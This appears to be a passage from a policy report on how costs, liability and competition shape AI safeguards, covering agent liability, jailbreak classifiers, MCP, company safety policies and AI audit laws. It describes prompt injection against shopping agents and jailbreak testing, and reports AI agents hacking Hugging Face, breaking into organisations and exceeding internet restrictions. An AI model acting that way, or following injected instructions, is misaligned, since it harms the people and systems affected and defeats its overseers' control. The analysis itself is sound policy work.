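The developers' contracts put most of the responsibility on the user. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, make users responsible for what OpenAI's agents do on their behalf, including purchases. Users must supervise the agent as closely as the task requires, watch their accounts and report errors to their bank. Anthropic likewise makes consumers responsible for all actions Claude takes for them. Loyal Agents surveyed the terms for four consumer AI products and found that paying for a subscription did not materially change how the terms allocated risk.

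When OpenAI launched an earlier agent in ChatGPT, chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged "new risks" and said people would need to learn how to use agents, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Transforms ChatGPT Into an AI Agent*. But an agent saves people time only if they don't have to watch everything it does.

These contracts don't remove customers' protection under payment law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains that American law typically limits a customer's liability for unauthorised payments to $50 on a credit card and up to $500 on a debit card, and card companies often waive even that liability. The bank that issued the card usually repays the customer and may then pass the loss to the merchant's bank.

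It is less clear whether a payment by a misled agent counts as unauthorised. According to *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an article by the American law firm Goodwin, the credit card rules treat a payment as authorised if whoever started it had "apparent authority" to do so. The article says this arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. The customer could still dispute a charge for goods that she didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed, and in practice the merchant then bears the loss. A large merchant may be able to shift the loss by contract to the platform that handles the agent's payments, but a small one probably can't.

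Suppose a malicious page persuades an agent to buy a $900 camera on its user's credit card. If the payment counts as unauthorised, the user loses at most $50, and the bank and the shop settle who bears the other $850. If it counts as authorised, she has to rely on a complaint about the goods, and may lose the whole $900 if the shop delivered what the agent ordered. If the page instead persuades the agent to send away her tax documents, the card rules don't help her.

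British law is no more settled. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) describes inconsistent outcomes when AI systems buy things for people. It also says the usual consumer remedies, such as a repair or a lower price, are often inadequate when a transaction can't be reversed. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons said there was no guidance on who is liable if an AI agent orders too much or pays the wrong merchant.

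A developer that bears only a small share of these losses has less reason to pay for a stronger safeguard, as the earlier decision rule implies. But it can still lose customers when its agent fails in public, and courts may not enforce every term in its contracts. OpenAI continues to spend money on finding attacks. No published document shows that OpenAI or Anthropic chose a weaker safeguard because users would bear the losses, so that motive remains an inference.

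### What one safeguard costs

The evidence about cost is better for a different safeguard, which tries to stop people from getting dangerous information out of a chatbot. Jailbreaks are attempts to get round a model's safety training, and a universal jailbreak works on many forbidden questions. Anthropic built classifiers, which are separate programs that check users' questions and the model's answers and block material such as instructions for making chemical weapons.

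Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying to beat without finding a universal jailbreak. But the prototype also refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of computing power, and Anthropic said it "might not be practical to deploy". The company built a version that used less computing power and tested it on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts.

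Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They write that the 2025 version's refusals and the computing power it needed had limited its use in real products. The table combines figures from that paper and Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

| | 2025 version | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |
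| Harmless requests refused | 0.38% more than without it | 0.05% |
| Measured benefit | Successful generated attacks fell from 86% to 4.4% | Human testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts |

Suppose a company charges $1.30 for answers that cost it $1 in computing, for a profit of 30 cents. The 2025 classifiers would reduce that profit to 6.3 cents, and the successor would reduce it to 29 cents. A rival that used no classifiers could easily undercut a company using the 2025 version but would gain little by undercutting one using the successor. The 2025 version would wrongly refuse about 3,800 of every million harmless requests, and the successor about 500.

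Most of the saving came from checking in two stages. The first check is very cheap to run because it uses calculations the model has already made while writing its answer. Only suspicious conversations go to a more expensive classifier. Anthropic had earlier tried a single classifier that read both sides of every conversation. It more than halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses, but it cost 50% more to run than the 2025 system, so the researchers looked for a less expensive way to get the same benefit.

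The two columns are not perfectly comparable. The 23.7% is relative to the cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the 1% is relative to that of Claude Opus 4, a more expensive model, so the same added cost would be a smaller percentage. The extra refusals in the first column amounted to about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations and could have been due to chance.

The benefits are even harder to compare, because Anthropic measured them in different ways. The closest to a common measure is how often human testers found serious weaknesses. They found 13 in 695,000 attempts against a system of the 2025 type and one in 198,000 against the successor. If the successor were no better, testers would find about 3.7 in 198,000 attempts on average, and would have a 12% chance of finding one or none. This assumes that the attempts were independent and the testers equally skilled, and the prizes and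 questions also changed between tests. The successor is probably stronger, but the evidence that it is cheaper is much firmer.

Neither version is perfect. When Anthropic opened the 2025 version to the public for a week, 339 people tried to beat it, and one found a universal jailbreak near the end. Anthropic pointed out that these people had an automatic grader that told them immediately whether they had succeeded, and that a real attacker would not have one. Testers had not found a universal jailbreak for the successor when Anthropic published its results. All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product, although many of the testers were outsiders.

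This is the clearest documented case of a developer turning down a safeguard partly because of its price. It also shows that the price can fall quickly. A company could reject such classifiers as too expensive in early 2025, but by early 2026 that reason no longer held.

### A connection standard that spread early

Competition can also lead a company to adopt what its rivals already use. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, is a common way to connect AI systems to tools such as calendars and databases. Connecting 10 AI products to 100 tools could take 1,000 pieces of software without a common method, but takes 110 with one, because each product and each tool needs only its own. MCP also has a network effect, because each new tool that supports the protocol makes it more useful to all the products.

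OpenAI and Google, Anthropic's two largest rivals, committed themselves to MCP before its access controls were settled. The first version of MCP had no common way to control who could use a tool over the internet. The specification of 26 March 2025 added one but made it optional. OpenAI announced its support that same week, and Google followed in April. A revision in June separated the computer that holds the data from the one that grants permission to use it, and another in November changed the access controls further.

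Altman said he supported MCP because it was popular, as one would expect from a network effect. But the timing alone doesn't prove that the network effect overrode security concerns. Many early tools ran on the user's own computer, where controls on access over the internet mattered less. OpenAI and Google may also have seen that joining early would let them influence the design.

MCP's designers also acted much faster than the payment-card industry did over WEP, adding access controls four months after first publishing the protocol. But a new specification doesn't update the tools people have already built, and an optional control protects only those who install it. Even good access controls wouldn't stop prompt injection, because a misled agent uses permissions its user gave it.

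### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards the company requires before it releases a model with dangerous capabilities. A version published in April 2025 added that OpenAI may lower these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

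OpenAI's reason was that a rival's unprotected system would already have raised the danger, so OpenAI's own safeguards could do less to reduce it. Suppose 100 people want to misuse a model, and OpenAI's safeguards would stop 90 of them. If a rival then releases an equally capable model without safeguards, and 70 of the 90 switch to it, OpenAI's safeguards stop only 20 people but cost as much as before.

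The argument is sound for a single company but dangerous if every company uses it. Each would need to be only a little more careful than the least careful developer, which would set the level for the rest. The requirement that overall risk must not meaningfully rise is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether the requirement is met.

Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Earlier versions had pledged to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Under version 3.0, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer in *The end of voluntary pauses*. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the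 world could end up less safe. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

OpenAI's clause allows it to weaken its safeguards after a rival has released something dangerous, while Anthropic's policy lets it continue because a rival is close behind, even if that rival has released nothing dangerous. Both companies named competition as a reason, so this motive doesn't have to be inferred. The policies don't show whether fear of losing revenue also played a part, though it would have encouraged the same changes.

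Both companies have also said they would prefer to slow down together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate its pace, and Altman said he agreed. Their situation resembles that of the firms in Farrell and Saloner's model, which wait for each other to switch. But an AI developer may gain a great deal by carrying on while the others slow down, so knowing each other's intentions might not be enough to get them to slow down.

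### When developers stopped anyway

In July 2026 OpenAI found that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company also kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

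OpenAI stopped again in September, saying it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the decision to summer incidents in which agents probed American government websites. The Press Trust of India, drawing on OpenAI's own report, said the trigger was a training run on 20 September in which an agent went beyond its internet restrictions.

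A few days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, after the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

These decisions almost certainly cost OpenAI money, although it has not said how much. Training delays hold up later products, and rivals were introducing new models. Anthropic launched one on 22 September, and Google announced one on 30 September. But OpenAI could still sell its main product, GPT-6 Astra, which it had begun releasing at the start of September, so by shelving the successor it gave up only an improvement.

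The stated reason for each pause was safety. OpenAI had other reasons to be careful by then, since a US senator had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating several AI companies. A company worried about lawsuits might well make the same decision as one worried about harm, so we can't tell from the pauses which concern mattered more.

The shelved release and the training pauses show that competitive pressure doesn't always override safety concerns. The shelved release is the stronger evidence, because OpenAI acted on its own tests before the public could use the model, whereas the training pauses followed incidents. OpenAI said it would resume the paused training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place, which left the company to decide when they were good enough.

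## How can rules demand better safeguards without fixing poor ones in place?

A rule can reward organisations for what a safeguard achieves rather than for having one, though this requires measuring the result, which is often difficult. It can also set out in advance how a method loses its approval if it fails. Some of the remedies below change what a mandate requires, some change who bears the losses when a safeguard fails, and others help a whole industry replace a standard together.

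### Naming the method or the result

A design standard requires a particular method, such as "encrypt shop networks with WPA", while a performance standard requires a result, such as "nobody outside the shop can read its card data", and leaves the method open. Under a performance standard like this, TJX's chief information officer would have had no grounds for believing that WEP was enough.

Design standards are easy to check but go out of date. *NIST's Software Un-Standards* (Choi, 2025) describes how NIST made COBOL the first federal standard programming language in 1972 and did not approve two more until 1980. For a time it told agencies to use only approved languages, but many used newer ones such as C anyway, and NIST dropped the restriction by the mid-1980s. The standards were meant to let programs run on different computers, so the delay mostly cost money. If a security standard lagged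 by eight years, attackers could spend that time exploiting weaknesses they already knew about.

Performance standards have their own problems, which Choi draws from *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, a 2017 article by the legal scholar Cary Coglianese. The measured result may not match the goal, organisations may neglect everything the test leaves out, and some will game the test. Such standards also work badly when organisations differ a great deal and the regulator can't measure what they achieve. California's furniture test didn't match its goal, because what it measured had little to do with how sofas burn.

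The best-known case of gaming is Volkswagen's. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in the company's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during those tests. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. An AI developer that knew which jailbreak attempts an official test contained could similarly train its safeguard to block those and little else. Regulators can make this harder by changing the test without notice and checking products already in use.

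Tests seem to work best on narrow components. NIST had more success checking whether each supplier's COBOL compiler, which translates COBOL into machine instructions, followed the standard. By the same reasoning, a regulator could test a classifier that blocks questions about chemical weapons much more easily than it could test whether a company is "safe".

### Relief only for safeguards that work

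Murdoch and Anderson proposed that regulators let banks shift fraud losses to customers only once the technology lets customers decide which payments to authorise. A European directive on electronic signatures had contemplated making customers liable for electronic payments if they had a secure device for signing them, and Murdoch and Anderson wrote that the word "only" was missing. Under their proposal, a bank that wanted to stop paying for fraud would first have to give its customers something like the $20 device.

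The earlier invented example shows the difference the word makes. The expected loss is $1m a year. The weak safeguard costs $0.1m and avoids $0.2m of that loss, while the strong one costs $0.5m and avoids $0.8m. Relief excuses the firm from its whole share of the loss.

| Share of the loss the firm bears | No relief | Relief for either safeguard | Relief for the strong one only |
|---|---|---|---|
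| 30% | Buys neither | Buys weak | Buys neither |
| 60% | Buys weak | Buys weak | Buys strong |
| 100% | Buys strong | Buys weak | Buys strong |

Relief for either safeguard is the worst rule for a firm that bears the whole loss, because the firm would then switch from a strong safeguard to a weak one. Relief for the strong safeguard alone improves the choice of firms that bear between half and two thirds of the loss. It does not change the choice of a firm that bears 30%, which would be spending $0.5m to avoid a bill of $0.3m. The law would first have to make such a firm bear more of the loss, as American rules on disputed cash withdrawals did with banks.

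Conditional relief also needs somebody to decide that a safeguard works, and victims bear the losses if that decision is wrong. Even a correct decision can become outdated as thieves adapt. Making relief lapse after two or three years unless the safeguard passes a new test would limit the damage. Visa did something similar in 2022, when it stopped supporting the old version of 3-D Secure and left the fraud losses with shops that had not switched.

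### Protection for following a framework

Ohio offered relief on much easier terms. Its Data Protection Act of 2018 gives a business a defence against lawsuits over a data breach if it has and follows a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework. The law lists six frameworks or groups of frameworks, the first three of which come from NIST. The defence is meant to counter cost pressure by giving businesses an added benefit from spending on security. Adoption is voluntary, so Lee, Geng and Raghunathan's finding that relief lowers welfare may not apply.

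Choi objects that following a NIST framework proves very little. Under the frameworks, an organisation studies its own risks and chooses its own precautions, so almost any choice complies. NIST's cybersecurity framework sorts organisations into tiers, but two organisations in the same tier may have little in common, and the tiers don't correspond to the chance of a break-in. He writes that most adopters have merely documented what they already do. He argues from the contents of the frameworks rather than from a count of breaches in Ohio.

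The frameworks do have a use, since a small company writing its first security programme may discover computers it had forgotten about, or learn that nobody is in charge of them. Choi also considers the argument that NIST could attract many participants with an easy framework and then raise the requirements, but he finds that NIST's revisions have not added objective measures.

Derek Bambauer and Melanie Teplinsky have proposed the reverse of Ohio's law, under which software developers would be automatically liable if they engaged in defined worst practices. Experts who can't agree on what makes network security good could probably have agreed by 2003 that WEP was inadequate. The drawback is that somebody must keep the list current, and companies may treat anything not on it as acceptable.

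An Illinois bill from February 2026 would have extended an approach like Ohio's to AI. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444 as introduced, would have exempted a developer from liability for critical harms caused by its most advanced models if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that had published both documents would therefore not have been liable for harm caused by carelessness alone.

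### Making every competitor pay

Companies find it hard to resist cutting costs when they pay for protection and their competitors don't. Hastings, Piersma and Sethumadhavan (2022), in *COMMAND*, suggest an "open mandate", under which every vendor must devote a fixed share of its resources, such as development money or a device's processor time, to security but may choose how. No vendor would gain a price or speed advantage by skimping, and the rule wouldn't prescribe methods that could become outdated. To make such a rule enforceable, they built software that estimates how much a protection slows a device down. The average error was below 1% for the two protections they tried.

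They also simulated contests between attackers and defenders under many combinations of settings, such as the number of attackers and how much a successful attacker could take. Without a mandate, defenders lost nothing in about 65% of the simulations. When every defender had to spend 10% of its assets on security, that share rose to about 73%, not counting the required spending as a loss. Raising the requirement to 20% added 7 percentage points, and raising it to 30% added 6 more.

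These figures are weaker evidence about real mandates than they seem. Each combination of settings counted equally, however unlikely it would be in practice, and the model assumes that security spending makes attacks more expensive.

A spending mandate can also penalise efficiency. The computing overhead of Anthropic's classifiers fell from 23.7% to about 1% between versions. If a rule had required 10% of computing to go to safety, the old version would have complied, but the new one, which is probably stronger, would not. Anthropic would have had to use the remaining 9% on some other safety measure, which might have been a valuable second safeguard or a waste.

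### Competitions for a replacement

When many organisations would switch to a better standard but none wants to go first, it helps if they all know which one to choose. An open competition can produce an obvious candidate. NIST has chosen encryption standards both with a competition and without one.

In 1973 and 1974 NIST asked for proposals for a standard way to encrypt unclassified government data, and received a single candidate, from a researcher at IBM. After reviewing it with the NSA, NIST published it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). Critics said the NSA had weakened it, and Choi writes that later evidence supported this. DES still became very popular, and it lasted until 1998 partly because the NSA repeatedly blocked stronger methods. By then, faster computers had made it obsolete.

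In the 1990s NIST proposed an encryption standard developed by the NSA, known as the Clipper Chip, under which the government would hold keys that could decrypt people's messages. Of the 320 public comments, 318 opposed it. NIST published the standard anyway, but it never became widely used.

NIST chose the successor to DES through a public competition and persuaded the NSA to play a minor role. The NSA chose not to enter an algorithm. NIST published the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001. Cryptographers praised the openness of the process, and AES became widely used. This is fairly good evidence that competitions build trust, although Clipper would probably have failed however NIST had chosen it, because few people want encryption that the government can undo.

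Choi thinks encryption is an exception. An encryption algorithm does one job, so experts can compare candidates on strength and speed. NIST never found an agreed way to measure the quality of software development as a whole. Similarly, a competition could compare AI watermarks on the same set of edited texts, but it could not pick the best way to run an AI company. One good competition doesn't guarantee another. Five years after AES, NIST approved Dual EC, which the NSA had supplied.

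### Review dates and reports of flaws

A standard can set an expiry date for its approval of a method, so that the approval ends unless somebody renews it. If flaws come to light at random times and reviews happen every five years, the average delay between finding a flaw and reviewing the method is two and a half years. A yearly review cuts that to six months, but it takes more staff time and makes companies reluctant to buy equipment whose approval may soon lapse.

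A withdrawal trigger is a defined event, such as a published attack that a second team has repeated, that immediately starts a review. NIST kept Dual EC after 2007 because it had no evidence that anyone held the secret number. If the trigger had been proof that somebody *could* hold it, that year's conference talk would have started a review, and NIST would have had to justify keeping the algorithm or generate a new Q. A trigger that starts a review is safer than one that imposes a ban, because a ban can push everyone into a hurried replacement, as when websites moved from one weak cipher to another, RC4.

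Researchers also need somewhere to report what they find. A public address for reports would cost little, but the Clipper comments show that a standards body can receive hundreds of objections and proceed anyway. One critic cited by Choi says NIST dismissed the objections on the grounds that a voluntary standard could do no harm. A rule requiring the body to publish each report and answer it within, say, 90 days would at least put its reasons on record.

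California considered a similar programme, which would enrol AI auditors and let the public report their misconduct. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of that bill, estimates that the programme would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year. That includes enrolment as well as complaints, so a route for reporting flaws in a standard should cost much less.

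### What the new AI rules reward

Illinois and California passed laws on AI audits in 2026. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and it will take effect in January 2027. California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reported.

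On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

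In September, OpenAI also called for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. A developer might claim that an agent can't leave its test environment, divide that claim into steps and give evidence for each. The developer bears the burden of proof and has to show how a safeguard would prevent the harm, not just that the safeguard exists. But a long argument can be weaker than it looks. If it has five independent steps, each 95% likely to be right, the chance that all five are right is 77%.

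Safety cases could also turn into paperwork. In 1983 NIST recommended that software developers write a detailed testing plan at the start of each project, but left most of the content to them. Choi concludes that complying with such standards came to mean producing documents to justify decisions case by case. A safety case will do better only if a reviewer with enough time and expertise can reject it.

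| Rule or proposal | What it rewards | Who chooses and pays the auditor | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Having a published safety framework and following it | The developer | The developer reviews its framework yearly, and a state agency can recommend changes to the law |
| California SB 813 | Having an audit, which can count as evidence in court | The developer, if it wants an audit | A state agency regularly reviews its criteria for verifiers |
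| California AB 1405 | Auditors that meet standards of independence and integrity | The state registers auditors | By amending the law |
| White House accord | Promised controls, with no legal penalty for lacking them | Presumably the company | No legal procedure |
| Safety cases | Evidence of safety, if somebody checks it | A law would have to say | A law would have to say |

### Illinois: a yearly audit of the developer's own rules

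The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies its audit requirement to developers that make the most computing-intensive models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Under the version the state Senate passed, these developers must, from 2028, publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an independent auditor each year to check that they have done both.

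The framework must say how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, what it does about them and how it uses outsiders to judge whether its safeguards work, but the text sets no minimum for how well the safeguards must work. A developer that promises little and keeps its promises can pass, while one that promises a lot and falls slightly short may have to publish a report saying so. That gives developers a reason to promise less in their frameworks. The EU's marking code leaves a similar gap, because each provider chooses its own test.

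Under the Illinois text, the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee can't depend on what it finds. But the developer decides whether to hire it again. Suppose an auditor earns $2m a year from a client, and a critical report would lower its chance of being rehired from 90% to 50%. The report would cost it $0.8m in expected fees for the next year, even though its contract is lawful. The text contains none of the measures that tackled this incentive in Gujarat, such as assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central fund.

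The law provides ways to add some of them. It makes large developers pay a share of the state agency's administrative costs, and legislators could extend those fees to pay for auditors that the agency assigns. The agency must also report every year, starting by January 2029, and may recommend changes to the law. By then it should have audits from 2028 to learn from, because each developer must publish a redacted copy of its auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

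The penalties are a weaker part of the law, with a maximum of $1m for a first violation and $3m for each later one. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, $1m is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the largest companies it is a far smaller share. An unfavourable published audit would probably worry developers more than the fine.

### California: an audit that a court can question

SB 813 creates a class of approved auditors, called independent verification organisations, which developers are not required to use. The enacted text, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for approving these auditors and procedures for removing them.

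Under the law's most useful clause, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit claiming that an AI system caused harm. According to the bill tracker LegiPlex, in *California Senate Bill SB813*, an earlier version could ultimately have protected developers of certified models from liability, as Ohio's law protects businesses that follow a framework. Under the enacted clause, an audit can count in the developer's favour, but the injured person's lawyer can ask which attacks the auditor tried and how many succeeded. A developer that expects those questions has a reason to pay for a demanding audit.

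That incentive could be weak. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, so one approved verifier's tests may be much easier than another's, and developers can choose between them. The agency can remove a verifier for misrepresentation, conflicts of interest or conduct that casts doubt on its competence. But the law doesn't require anyone to repeat a sample of audits, as the Gujarat researchers did to catch false readings. Verifiers report to the agency and the legislature each year on their methods, governance and funding, but they don't have to include what their audits found.

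A court can look into the findings, but only after somebody has been harmed and has sued a developer that chose to have an audit.
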